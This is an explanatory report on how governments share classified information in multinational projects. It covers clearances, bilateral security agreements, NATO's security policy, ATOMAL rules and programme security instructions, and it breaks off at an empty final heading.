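# Security clearances and classified-information agreements in multinational projects

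## What must be in place before one country's secrets can be used in a joint project?

Classified information is information that a government has marked as needing protection, at a level that reflects the harm disclosure would do. Each government has its own markings, its own vetting and its own laws against leaks. When several countries build a submarine or a satellite together, they have to carry secrets across those separate systems, and no authority above them can order any one of them to hand something over. They rely instead on agreements with one another and on two kinds of official finding. A personnel clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. A facility clearance is its finding that a company or laboratory site can protect such information up to a stated level. In each country one body, the national security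 authority, answers for protecting classified information under international agreements. (Officials often shorten the name to NSA, which here has nothing to do with the American intelligence agency.)

Suppose an engineer in country B needs a SECRET drawing belonging to country A to fit a sonar array into a hull her firm is building. She can open it only if all of these conditions are met. The two governments must have a classified-information agreement, and A must decide to release the drawing. She and her firm must both have clearances, and her job must require this particular drawing. The firm must also have a computer system that its government has approved for SECRET files.

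### An agreement between the governments

A first needs to know what obligations B's government would have to it once the drawing crossed the border. An agreement sets these out. The Government of Canada's *International bilateral security instruments* describes such agreements as formal documents that set a shared protocol for handling classified or protected information. Britain has two main kinds, according to the UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020). A general security agreement is a binding treaty that covers all classified information passing between two governments and their contractors. A defence security arrangement covers only defence information and often has the lesser status of a memorandum of understanding. Governments can also write an arrangement for a single project.

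The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) requires British officials who receive another country's information without an agreement to protect it at least to the standard for OFFICIAL, the tier that covers most ordinary public-sector paperwork. They may choose a higher tier but don't have to, so if B were Britain, A would be relying on their discretion to protect its SECRET drawing above that minimum.

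### Matching the levels

An agreement also has to establish which of country B's classification levels matches country A's SECRET. Governments do this with a table that pairs their levels, which works because most of them grade information by the harm its compromise could cause. In Britain, for example, the Cabinet Office reserves SECRET for information whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security or foreign relations, and TOP SECRET for cases where the damage could be exceptionally grave.

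The table below lists NATO's four classification levels beside those of three members. An annex to *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) gives the German names, and official rules from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia match them to NATO's. German officials therefore handle COSMIC TOP SECRET, for example, as STRENG GEHEIM.

| NATO | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
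|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | STRENG GEHEIM |
| NATO SECRET | SECRET | SECRET | GEHEIM |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL | none (treat as SECRET) | VS-VERTRAULICH |
| NATO RESTRICTED | none | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | VS-NUR FÜR DEN DIENSTGEBRAUCH |

The levels match in the top two rows but not in the bottom two. Britain once had both lower levels, in a six-tier system that ran from UNCLASSIFIED to TOP SECRET. The government replaced that system in 2014 and dropped CONFIDENTIAL, according to Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?* British treaties now lack that level. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026), the British entry for Hungary's third level, "Bizalmas!", is "No equivalent", and Britain undertakes to protect such material as if it were SECRET. The Ministry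 of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021) has the same rule for the European Union's CONFIDENTIAL papers.

Rounding up a classification keeps the partner's information safe, but a British official who has filed a partner's CONFIDENTIAL paper with the SECRET ones may then ask the partner's own staff for SECRET clearances before they can read it. The UK Government's guide to exchanges warns officials against this.

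The RESTRICTED level is even harder to match between countries. The United States has no such level, so Americans who hold a German paper marked VS-NUR FÜR DEN DIENSTGEBRAUCH (roughly, "for official use only") need separate handling rules for it. Canada no longer has the level either. *International security issues*, a chapter of a since-replaced contractor manual from Public Services and Procurement Canada, told firms to guard foreign RESTRICTED papers like Canada's own "Protected A" material, with some extra safeguards. It also told them to write the country of origin beside the marking, as in "RESTRICTED (Italy)".

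Britain's entry in that row, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, is strictly a marking within the OFFICIAL tier and not a level of its own. It is also a looser match than the table suggests. British staff may sometimes send their own OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material abroad unencrypted when no suitable encryption is available, but this exception generally does not extend to a partner's RESTRICTED material. The UK Government's *UK Belgium Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2023) lists no British equivalent for Belgium's CONFIDENTIEL, and it covers OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in a separate paragraph because there is no matching Belgian level.

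The engineer is lucky in this respect. Her drawing is SECRET, and every country in the table has a SECRET level.

### A's decision to release the drawing

Even with an agreement in force, B has no right to A's drawing. The treaty between Britain and Hungary, for example, says that nothing in it compels either country to exchange anything. A therefore has to decide whether to release this drawing, or a class of drawings that includes it.

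The UK Government's guide to exchanges lists five tests for British officials to apply before sharing classified material with a partner. They must have a demonstrable business requirement for sending it, and the recipient must have a clear need to know it. The originator must already have consented. The partner must be able and willing to protect the material, and the two sides must have agreed how. Canada's old manual set out a similar sequence. Officials first asked whether release would support an authorised Canadian government programme. Then, before anything left the country, they obtained a security assurance from the other government, which is written confirmation that the receiving person or facility holds a clearance at a stated level.

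The firm in A that made the drawing cannot decide whether to release it. Under the UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), only a government or an international organisation can be the originator of classified information, even when a contractor creates it under contract. The draughtsman in A therefore cannot send his drawing to the engineer in B on his own authority, even if their firms are partners on the hull.

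A can also limit release by nationality. Britain's UK EYES ONLY marking, which officials may put on SECRET and TOP SECRET material, keeps that material from foreign nationals unless its creator consents. The Cabinet Office says this restriction is unrelated to clearance. If A's officials had put such a marking on the drawing, even the highest clearance B grants would not entitle the engineer to see it.

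### The engineer and her firm

If A agrees, the engineer needs a personnel clearance to at least SECRET, and her own country's government will usually vet her. If she is a national of neither A nor B, she may also need A's written approval, whatever clearance she holds. Britain and Hungary have that rule between them.

Her firm needs a facility clearance if it will keep or use the drawing on its premises. Britain does not require one of a contractor whose own premises will never hold material at CONFIDENTIAL or above, so the firm might not need one if the engineer reads the drawing only at a government establishment. A's officials check clearances with B's officials, because governments confirm them to each other and do not take a contractor's word for them.

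Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person sees only the classified information the job requires. The engineer fitting the sonar array may see classified information about it, but a colleague designing the galley may not, even with the same clearance and employer. Within government, the Cabinet Office asks staff to balance this rule against a "need to share", because information no one can see is of little use, but it tells them to enforce need-to-know strictly for partners' information. Use is limited too, so if A supplied the drawing for this hull, the firm needs A's permission to use it for another customer's boat.

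Some material also requires a briefing before access. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* is a sample text containing the minimum American agencies and contractors must tell a person before first giving them access to NATO classified information.

The last requirement is an approved computer system. The engineer cannot open the drawing on the firm's ordinary network or her own laptop. If B is Britain, she needs a system that the government has approved for UK SECRET, and the firm must also guard against TEMPEST, the risk that an eavesdropper reconstructs data from the stray signals equipment gives off. When the file is sent, a system that meets B's requirements may still use encryption that A does not trust. Britain and Hungary, for example, require methods that both accept. For one drawing, A could avoid the problem by sending a paper copy through government channels.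 A team that works every day from a shared digital model of the hull cannot do this, so it needs approved systems at both ends and an approved link between them.

### Who controls the drawing afterwards

The drawing still belongs to A after the engineer receives it. Originator control is the rule that whoever created classified information decides who else may receive it and how it may be used. B may not lower the marking, use the drawing for a new purpose or pass it to a third country unless A agrees. B's government has some freedom within its own country. Under the UK-Hungary Agreement, for example, the receiving government may share material among its own departments if they need it for their work.

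The strength of the originator's control depends on the wording. Under the UK Government's guide, British holders must respect an originator's refusal to let them publish something. Britain and Hungary made their ban on disclosure subject to national law. A government that receives a demand for publication must notify the other and consult it in writing before deciding. The final decision therefore seems to lie with the government that holds the document rather than with the originator.

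The rule is harder to apply when a document combines material from several countries. Suppose B's engineer writes an installation report using A's SECRET drawing, B's hull measurements and country C's CONFIDENTIAL performance data for the array. The report takes the highest classification of anything in it, so it is SECRET. It also has three originators, and B controls only the measurements, even though its engineer wrote the report.

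If C's engineers ask for a copy, B needs A's consent, because the report contains A's drawing. If A's engineers ask, B needs C's consent. A supplier in a fourth country can have the full report only if all three governments agree. B also cannot declassify the report by itself. For every member of the project to read everything, each government has to release its material to each of the others. Counted separately, that is six permissions among three countries and twenty among five.

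The same thing happens inside a single office. Canada's old manual allowed foreign nationals working for Canadian contractors on a limited clearance to see information from Canada and their own country. For a third country's information, the firm had to obtain that country's written approval through the Canadian government. Under a rule like that, one of C's nationals at the engineer's firm could read the measurements and the performance data, but not the drawing without such approval.

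Authors can put each country's material in its own annex, so that they can share the rest of the report without it. Governments can also agree the permissions in advance for a whole programme, in a rulebook called a programme security instruction.

### Domestic reciprocity and mutual recognition

People use the word "reciprocity" for two different arrangements and often confuse them in public debate about clearances. In domestic reciprocity, one agency accepts a clearance granted by another agency of the same country. For example, the US Department of Energy might take on someone whom the Department of Defense has cleared, without vetting her again.

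Under mutual recognition, one country accepts clearances granted by another without vetting the person or site again. The engineer in B needs this from A. Under the UK-Hungary Agreement, for example, one government writes to the other with the person's name, date and place of birth, nationality and employer, the reason for asking and the level required. The other replies with the clearance's level and expiry date, or says that the person has none. The treaty does not require it to send the vetting file. Either government may ask the other to review a clearance if it has a valid reason for doubt, and each must tell the other if it withdraws or downgrades a clearance it has confirmed.

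Two agencies of one country work under the same law, and their government can order them to accept each other's vetting decisions. Country A has no such power over country B's vetters, so it relies on a treaty and its own opinion of how well B vets people.

Reforming how a country's agencies accept each other's clearances can therefore leave recognition between countries unchanged, and vice versa. If every American agency accepted every other agency's clearances, that would not help a German engineer get an American drawing. Two allies could recognise each other's clearances in full while an engineer who moved between two ministries in her own country still had to be vetted again. Mutual recognition also covers only clearances. A's officials could accept without question that B has properly vetted the engineer and inspected her firm, and still decide not to release the drawing.

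## How does NATO's security policy let its members share classified information?

In 1997 NATO's members concluded a single Agreement for the Security of Information, and countries that have joined the alliance since then have joined the agreement too. So if countries A and B both belong to NATO, and the hull their firms are building is part of a NATO programme, their governments need no new agreement before A releases the sonar drawing. This saves a great deal of negotiating, because NATO's 32 members would need 496 treaties if each pair had its own.

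### What the members promise one another

The agreement covers information that NATO produces or that a member submits to NATO. It also covers a member's national secrets when that member passes them to another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. This last category includes A's drawing, even though A's officials marked it under their own law and it may never pass through a NATO office.

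Article 1 requires B to protect the drawing, keep A's classification on it, and use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty. B may not disclose it outside NATO unless the originator consents. Article 2 requires each member to set up a national security authority for NATO matters and to apply standards that give classified information a common degree of protection. Under Article 3, each member must clear its own nationals before they take up duties that could give them access to anything at CONFIDENTIAL or above. Members must also help with one another's vetting on request.

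NATO's detailed rules are in its security policy, C-M(2002)49, which the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, issued in June 2002 and revised as REV1 in November 2020. Enclosure C covers personnel and Enclosure G covers industry. Each enclosure has a directive, also binding, that sets out the working procedures. The *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) dates from the same month as REV1. The *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) comes from an earlier overhaul, in which the Council also amended Enclosure G, as *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015) records. DKSI, Bulgaria's information security commission, lists REV1 and both directives among NATO's rules, and NATO does not appear to have published a later revision of any of them.

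### Who runs the system

National security authorities do most of the work. They vet people, grant and withdraw clearances, confirm them to other governments and oversee the firms in their own country. A government may assign the industrial part to a separate designated security authority. NATO's industrial directive requires whichever body is responsible to have the means to bind contractors to its security requirements and the right to inspect and approve what they do.

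Every NATO member sits on the Security Committee, which examines policy questions for the Council and approves the directives. The committee adopted the industrial directive under NATO's silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The process seems to have been slow, since the working paper's reference number dates it to 2011 and the paper was on its eleventh revision when the committee approved the directive in 2015.

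The NATO Office of Security coordinates the system and inspects how the members, and NATO's own commands and agencies, protect NATO information. If it found B's vetting weak, it could press B to improve, but only B can vet the engineer there or withdraw her clearance. NATO does not publish the inspection reports, so outsiders have little way to judge how evenly the members meet the common standard.

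### How a person gets a NATO clearance

The engineer's managers first decide whether her post requires access to NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. For NATO RESTRICTED she needs no clearance, only a need to know, a briefing and a signed acknowledgement of her duties. If the post does require a clearance, she fills in a questionnaire and B's national security authority investigates her. NATO's personnel directive sets the minimum:

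| | NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET | COSMIC TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|
| Period the enquiries cover | Last 5 years, or since age 18 if shorter | Last 10 years (7 with interviews), or since age 18 if shorter |
| Checks | Questionnaire; identity and nationality; security, criminal and police records | The same, plus finances, education, employment, military service and interviews |
| Longest validity | 10 years | 7 years |

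For a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance, investigators interview the applicant and people who can give an unbiased account of her. If investigators cannot cover some part of her life, they must make up for it by other means, such as asking a country where she lived or worked to check its records.

B's authority then assesses its findings against fourteen concerns, which range from espionage and membership of violent organisations to alcohol abuse, unexplained wealth and illnesses that may impair judgement. It can also consider relatives who might influence her. Many of these concerns are matters of degree. Debts, or a husband whom a foreign intelligence service could pressure, need not disqualify her if her own loyalty and reliability are beyond dispute. A second nationality, even a non-NATO one, need not disqualify her either, provided the authority is satisfied that she has no conflict of loyalty.

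After her NATO briefing, she must acknowledge her obligations in a way she cannot later deny. B's authority then confirms her clearance to whoever is relying on it, so she does not normally carry the proof herself. The authority either sends a form directly to the NATO body concerned or includes the information in a request for a visit. People usually mean this form when they refer to a "NATO clearance certificate", which is its name in the 2015 industrial directive. The 2020 personnel directive uses the name "Personnel Security Clearance Confirmation".

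Like a reply under the UK-Hungary Agreement, the form gives the level and expiry date of her clearance but has no field for what the investigators found. A's officials learn that B has cleared her, but not how close the decision was. Each country issues the form in its own way. In Britain, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, sponsors must apply through an online portal and must also send an email if they need a COSMIC TOP SECRET certificate.

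### What happens after the clearance

A SECRET clearance can last ten years. During that time, the personnel directive makes the employer responsible for day-to-day monitoring. The employer must train cleared staff regularly and report any security concern to the authority that cleared them. Staff should report changes in their personal circumstances, especially if they hold a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance. If B's authority suspends or withdraws the engineer's clearance, it must tell her employer at once, and everyone who received confirmation of the clearance must also be told. The employer must then deny her access to NATO information and remind her that she must continue to protect what she has already seen.

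When a clearance renewal runs late, NATO has different rules for its own staff and for contractors. A NATO command may keep an employee at work on an expired clearance if her government confirms that the renewal is under way, the command accepts the risk, and it reviews the decision every six months. The personnel directive sets no limit on how long this can continue. Under NATO's industrial directive, a contractor's employee gets at most twelve more months, and only if her government has started the renewal. After that she loses access to anything at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above.

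People can sometimes get access without the clearance normally required. Some members can issue an interim clearance while vetting continues, if the applicant presents no apparent risk. In exceptional cases, a one-star general or a civilian of equal rank may let a person see specific items one level above their clearance for up to six months. In an emergency, a member or the head of a NATO body may give access to people who have no suitable clearance. Interpreters without one may work with COSMIC TOP SECRET material if an activity depends on a native speaker. The rules are stricter for contractors' staff, whose exceptional access requires the originator's prior approval, is limited to citizens of NATO countries, and goes no higher than NATO SECRET.

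### When a firm needs a facility clearance

A firm must hold a facility clearance before it wins a NATO contract that involves information at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. It does not always need one to bid. NATO's industrial directive makes that depend on where the bidder will see classified material:

- If the bidder must keep or produce such material on its own premises to prepare the bid, it needs the clearance first.
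- If the bidder can read the material at the contracting authority's premises, the people who read it need personnel clearances, but the firm does not yet need a facility clearance.
- If the bid involves no such material, neither the firm nor its staff need a clearance at that stage, and the tender should warn bidders that the winner will need one.

A small firm that has never done classified work can therefore compete for many contracts. If the buyer selects it, the buyer asks the firm's national authority to start clearing it, and cannot award the contract until the authority confirms the result. This can delay the work after the buyer has chosen a supplier. However, the directive lets the buyer, after consulting the national authority, allow the firm to begin the NATO RESTRICTED parts of the job, provided the contract ends if the clearance is not granted. Losing bidders have fifteen working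 days to return any classified papers they received.

Before granting the clearance, the national authority must assess the company's integrity and security arrangements, any foreign ownership or influence, and the clearances of its owners, directors and relevant staff. Each country decides how its authority carries out the assessment. The company must also appoint a facility security officer, who must be a cleared employee, a citizen of a NATO country, and either a manager or someone who reports directly to one.

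NATO's rules do not require a facility clearance for RESTRICTED work, but some members' national laws require their firms to have one. Bidders from different countries can therefore face different requirements for the same RESTRICTED contract.

A firm that holds no classified information on its own premises may still need cleared staff, for example to work at NATO headquarters. The UK government's *Industry Security Notice Number 2014/03* (2014) set out how British firms without a facility clearance could obtain NATO personnel clearances in such cases.

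If a firm in country B hires a citizen of country C, another NATO member, B's security authority must normally obtain a clearance or an assurance from C. As a fallback, B may grant the clearance itself if its law allows this, the employee has lived in B for at least five consecutive years, B's records show nothing against her, and the work stays below COSMIC TOP SECRET. B must still ask C to confirm that it knows of no reason to refuse her a clearance.

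### Who controls a programme's information

The engineer's installation report had three originators, each of whom could veto who else read it. NATO programmes simplify this somewhat by separating background from foreground information. Background information is what a participant generated outside the programme and brought to it, such as A's drawing, which A still controls. Foreground information comes out of the programme's own work, and the participants jointly decide its classification and when to lower it. If the programme paid for the hull measurements, B would no longer control them alone.

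NATO membership does not entitle a country to either kind. Article 1 of the 1997 agreement restricts only disclosure outside NATO, but NATO's industrial directive leaves release to the programme's participants, "even for releases to other NATO nations". A fourth member that wants the sonar data has to ask the participants, even though it has signed the same agreement and its engineers hold the same NATO clearances.

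A NATO agency or office that manages a programme with material at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above must write these release procedures into a programme security instruction, together with a guide that gives the classification of each part of the work. The participating countries' security authorities must approve both.

Shared computer systems need joint approval as well. If the digital model of the hull runs on machines in three countries, all three countries' accreditation authorities take part in approving the system. Moving paper documents is simpler but still slow. An employee may carry a NATO SECRET document across a border by hand only if the usual official channels would cause an unacceptable delay, and she needs a courier certificate signed by both her security officer and her government. COSMIC TOP SECRET material has to go abroad by diplomatic pouch or military courier instead.

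### Atomic information

NATO's members share nuclear secrets under separate rules, known by the marking ATOMAL, which rest on a treaty they drew up in Paris in June 1964. According to the American treaty record, *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, the treaty took effect on 12 March 1965, after every member had notified the United States of its acceptance. The Council declassified the treaty's security annex in 1998 and its technical annex in 2000, and the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, printed both in *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020).

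The United States holds most of the power in NATO's arrangement for sharing atomic information. The English text in the Government of Sweden's *Avtal mellan parterna i Nordatlantiska fördraget om samarbete avseende nukleär information* (2024) commits the United States to share this information with NATO and with members that need it for their NATO functions, but the United States determines what is necessary for the purposes the treaty lists. Other members that share their own atomic information do so under further agreements on the same or similar terms.

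A country that joins NATO does not automatically join this treaty. The Czech Republic ratified it about nine months after entering NATO, Finland after fourteen months, and Bulgaria and Albania after almost two years, according to *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for co-operation* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

Finland ratified the agreement in June 2024, but American law also requires the president to approve the exchange of atomic information. The approval for Finland and Sweden appears in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Provision of Atomic Information to Finland and Sweden*. It is addressed to the Secretary of War, a title the American defence secretary took up in September 2025, so Finland waited more than a year after ratifying for the president's approval.

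The form that confirms a person's NATO clearance has to state separately whether it covers ATOMAL, so an ordinary NATO SECRET clearance is not enough for access to ATOMAL information.

### Release to non-members

A NATO contract with a firm outside the alliance counts as a release of information, even if the firm only makes a bracket from a classified drawing. The firm's country normally needs a security agreement with NATO. If it has none, NATO's industrial directive allows a member that has its own security agreement with that country to sponsor the contract. The sponsor must then give NATO a written promise, signed on the recipient's behalf, to protect NATO information as strictly as the sponsor's own information. This promise is called a "Security Assurance" in the directive, but it does not confirm a clearance. If a different member has jurisdiction over the body placing the contract,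 that member must also consent in writing.

Citizens of non-member countries sometimes serve in a member's armed forces or ministries. For example, an Australian officer might be a full member of a British naval staff. NATO's personnel directive allows her to see NATO information if a specified NATO operation or programme requires it. Britain must also be willing to share its own classified information of a similar type and level with Australia. Her vetting must have been as rigorous as a NATO national's, and British authorities must be able to take legal action against her if she mishandles the information. Even then, she may not see ATOMAL material.

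### The European Union's rules

The EU protects its own classified information in a similar way, with four levels and clearances granted by national authorities, but the legal basis is more scattered. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2011) was based on the Council's power to set its own rules of procedure. Decision 2013/488/EU replaced it and is now in force. The European Commission has separate rules in Decision 2015/444. In 2011, the member states also made an agreement among themselves to protect EU classified information and national secrets that they exchange in the EU's interests.

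At the European Commission, the official who authorises the spending is responsible for writing the minimum security standards into each classified contract. The guidelines of the Council of the EU bind its own secretariat, but member states "should" use them only as a benchmark when they award contracts. NATO's industrial directive is mandatory for its members, so on paper NATO has more control over how governments run classified contracts.

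### Where the scheme stops

NATO's vetting rules are minimum standards, which members can meet in quite different ways. B could clear the engineer for NATO SECRET with a questionnaire, an identity check and a search of official records. A might also examine its own applicants' bank accounts and interview their former employers, which the personnel directive permits but does not require at that level. Both would issue the same form. The directive leaves many other choices to national law, including whether to grant interim clearances. A must accept these differences when the information is NATO's, but it can take them into account when deciding whether to release a national secret.

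The more serious limit is that the 1997 agreement covers only NATO information and secrets that members exchange for NATO purposes. If A and B built the hull as a project between their two navies, outside NATO, the agreement would not cover A's drawing, even though both countries belong to NATO and the engineer's clearance had not changed. Her firm also could not use NATO documents from an earlier programme to work on the new hull, because Article 1 restricts them to NATO purposes.

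Governments can sometimes solve this by bringing a project into NATO. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain run the Eurofighter combat aircraft programme through a NATO agency, although most NATO members have no part in it. The Council must approve such an arrangement by consensus, so a country with no stake in the project could block it. It also works poorly for a partnership in which a non-member is central. Australia is not in NATO, so AUKUS, its submarine and technology partnership with Britain and the United States, has to rely on agreements between the three governments.

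## What do bilateral security agreements require, and how does a programme put them into practice?

Governments that share secrets outside a NATO programme usually do so under a general security agreement. NATO allies also sign these with one another. Canada and Greece signed one in October 2026, which should help Canadian firms win work in Greece, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canada and Greece sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2026). NATO's common agreement would not cover a purely Greek contract.

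Canada's agreement with Japan is a useful example because it is recent and Japan is outside NATO. The two governments signed it in Tokyo on 8 July 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026 (*Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of Japan*, Canada Treaty Series, 2026). Suppose country A is Canada and country B is Japan, so the engineer works for a Japanese firm and her SECRET sonar drawing is Canadian.

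### What Canada and Japan agreed

Under Article 1 of the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of Canada* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), neither government has to share anything. Canadian officials still decide whether to release the drawing, and the duties in the other articles begin only if they do.

Article 5 matches Canada's SECRET with two Japanese markings, *gokuhi* and *tokutei himitsu* ("specially designated secret"). Japanese officials put one of these on the drawing, along with Canada's name. They must then protect the drawing as well as Japan's own documents at that level, but they follow Japanese procedures.

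Canada also has three "Protected" grades for sensitive information outside its classified levels. Japan has no equivalent grades, so it handles Protected C papers as if they were SECRET, and Protected B and A papers as if they were CONFIDENTIAL. Spain has a level below CONFIDENTIAL and matches Protected A with it, under the Canada Treaty Series' *Agreement between the Government of Canada and the Government of the Kingdom* (2026). A Protected A paper may therefore need stricter handling in Japan than in Spain. The Spanish marking SECRETO is also easy to misread, because it corresponds to Canada's TOP SECRET. A Canadian SECRET paper is treated as RESERVADO in Spain.

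Canada keeps originator control of the drawing and can set further limits on it in writing. Japan needs Canada's written approval to release the drawing to a third party. That term includes people from third countries but excludes anyone who holds a clearance, has a need to know and gets access through a contractor. The engineer's Australian colleague could therefore apparently see the drawing if Japan had cleared him, unless Canada had ruled this out.

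Britain and Belgium are stricter about nationality in their own treaty, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2023). A cleared Belgian who is also a Canadian citizen may see British SECRET material without Britain's written approval, but needs it for TOP SECRET. Someone who is only Canadian needs approval for both.

Before Canadian officials give a classified drawing to an engineer at a Japanese firm, a Japanese authority must assure them that she has both a need to know and a clearance at the right level. Her rank, post or clearance alone does not entitle her to see it. Anyone who translates the notes on the drawing into Japanese must meet the same two conditions, and the translation needs the same controls as the original. Japan must also check that the firm can protect the drawing, ensure that someone there is responsible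 for security, and inspect the site at the start and periodically afterwards.

If the drawing goes missing, Japan must investigate. It must tell Canada promptly, even if it only suspects a loss, and later report in writing what it found and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The agreement between Britain and Belgium requires less. Each country must investigate suspected incidents on its own territory, but must report the outcome to the other only if the incident compromised classified information.

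Canada has few ways to enforce these promises. The two governments must settle any dispute by consulting each other, with no court or arbitrator. Canadian security officials may visit Japanese sites to see how the rules work in practice, but only if Japan consents. Japan's duties also apply only as far as its own laws allow, although it must notify Canada if a change in those laws would affect the protection of Canadian information. Canada's main sanction is probably to stop sending information, which it is free to do because it has no obligation to send any.

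The agreement renews automatically each year unless one government gives notice at least 90 days before the year ends. Britain and Belgium can each leave their agreement at any time on six months' notice. Under both agreements, a government that leaves must continue to protect the classified information it has already received.

### What a firm must accept

Firms do not sign the treaties between governments, so the governments have to bind them in other ways. The Canada-Japan agreement covers this briefly, without using the term "facility clearance", and the UK-Belgium agreement covers it in much more detail.

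If Britain wants a Belgian firm to make a component from a SECRET drawing, the British security authority first asks its Belgian counterpart to confirm the site's facility clearance, much as governments confirm a person's clearance. If the site has none, Britain can ask Belgium to issue one. Either way, Britain must have written confirmation that the firm and the relevant staff are cleared before it places the contract.

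The contract itself must contain fifteen provisions, most of which turn the governments' duties into duties of the firm. For example, the firm must:

- show the material only to cleared and briefed people who need it for the contract
- use the material only for the purpose for which it received it
- get the originating government's written permission before disclosing anything to outsiders, unless national law requires disclosure
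- report any actual or suspected security incident immediately
- put substantially the same terms into any subcontract that involves classified information.

The contract includes a security aspects letter, which identifies the parts of the work that need protection. Britain sends the relevant pages to the Belgian authority, which monitors the firm's conduct. None of this applies to a contract that goes no higher than OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or its Belgian counterpart, for which Britain only has to ensure that the firm has a legal duty to protect the information properly.

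### The wait between signature and entry into force

A signed agreement takes effect only after each government has completed its domestic procedures and notified the other. The Canada-Japan agreement took effect on the date of the last diplomatic note. Britain and Belgium chose the first day of the second month after the later notification, which adds between one and two months.

The table below gives the waits for four agreements. The Ukrainian dates come from the Canada Treaty Series' *Agreement Between Canada and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (2026).

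| Agreement | Signed | In force | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada-Japan | 8 July 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 191 |
| Canada-Spain | 9 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 218 |
| Canada-Ukraine | 3 December 2024 | 7 April 2026 | 490 |
| UK-Belgium | 1 December 2020 | 1 May 2023 | 881 |

Four agreements are too few to establish a typical wait, and these figures leave out the time the governments spent negotiating before they signed. A long wait does less harm if the two countries already have an arrangement in place. Britain and Belgium, for example, had a memorandum of understanding on classified defence information from April 1981 until the new agreement took effect.

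Canada and France signed an agreement on 12 June 2026 that covers defence, security and advanced technologies. *Canada and France sign General Security of Information Agreement* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists artificial intelligence among the fields in which France is an important partner. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced that the agreement would make it easier to exchange classified information on AI "once in force". Canada does not appear to have announced since then that the agreement is in force. By 5 December 2026, 176 days had passed since the signing, which is still less than the shortest wait in the table. The agreement with Greece was also not yet in force when Canada announced it.

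### How many agreements does a project need?

If every pair of countries in a project needs its own bilateral agreement, n countries need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, because each country has n − 1 partners and each agreement covers two countries. Three countries need 3 agreements, ten need 45, and NATO's 32 members would need 496. A country that joins a group of ten has to conclude ten new agreements.

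These figures are upper limits, because many pairs of allies already have an agreement and two countries that never exchange secrets do not need one. In principle, ten countries could manage with nine agreements if one hosted the project and the others dealt only with the host. But the host could not show Belgian data to Spanish engineers without Belgium's consent, and Belgium might well refuse because it would have no direct promise from Spain to protect the data.

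A project that relies on several new agreements has to wait until the last one takes effect. Canada signed with Ukraine nine months before it signed with Spain, but the two agreements took effect eight days apart. A Canadian project with Japan, Spain and Ukraine could not have relied on all three of Canada's agreements until 15 April 2026. It would also have needed agreements between each pair of the other three countries.

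A single multilateral agreement like NATO's saves the most work in a large, growing group, because each new member accepts the existing text. But every government has to accept the same terms, so one country's objection can delay everyone else. Separate bilateral agreements are easier to adapt to each partner's laws. Canada, for example, used them to settle how Japan and Spain would handle its Protected papers.

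Canada also signed an agreement with an organisation, the European Space Agency, on 16 April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and European Space Agency sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2026). It later signed separate agreements with France and Greece, both members of the agency, so it evidently did not regard one kind of agreement as a substitute for the other.

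Even under a multilateral agreement, each government still decides which of its secrets to release. The partners in a project also have to agree how to classify what they produce, who may see it, how their staff will visit one another's sites, and how documents and equipment will cross borders.

### Turning an agreement into working rules

Two governments can settle some of these points in an implementing arrangement, which sets out procedures for their security offices. The United States and the Netherlands have a general security agreement from August 1960, but the agreement's definitions were out of date by the time their defence departments wrote Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations*. The departments replaced the definitions for the purposes of the arrangement, without changing the treaty. They also stated that the arrangement creates no rights or obligations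 under international law, which probably makes it easier to revise than a treaty.

This arrangement covers practical matters that a treaty tends to leave out. For example, a customer might raise the classification of some work after signing a contract, forcing the firm to buy new safes or clear more staff. If the change increases the firm's security costs or delays delivery, the two sides must adjust the price or the schedule.

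A project with several partners also needs a programme security instruction. Without one, a firm working with engineers from three countries might have to follow three sets of rules for the same drawing.

Governments rarely have to write this rulebook from scratch, because the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group (MISWG) has produced a template. The group brings together officials from the national authorities that oversee industrial security, and it meets in full once a year. Countries attend as members or aspirants, and international organisations as observers, according to SEPOS's *Multinational Industrial Security Working Group* (2023), a page from Switzerland's State Secretariat for Security Policy. HSToday reported that American officials at the 2023 meeting counted "36 plus partner nations".

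The group's template, MISWG (1989), is for defence programmes outside NATO. It is not binding, but the group asks governments to use it whenever they can. A joint programme office issues the finished instruction after every participating country's security authority has approved it, and any later change also needs the approval of all of them. This protects each country from rules it has not accepted, but it also lets a single authority block a revision.

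The instruction has annexes for details that vary between programmes, including a list of the responsible officials in each country, a classification guide, and plans for visits, freight and computer systems. MISWG last amended this version of the template in 1993, and the template still lists carbon paper, typewriter ribbons and punched cards as documents. A modern programme has to put most of its rules for shared networks in the computer annex. MISWG has since set up groups on cybersecurity and supply-chain security.

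### Information the partners create together

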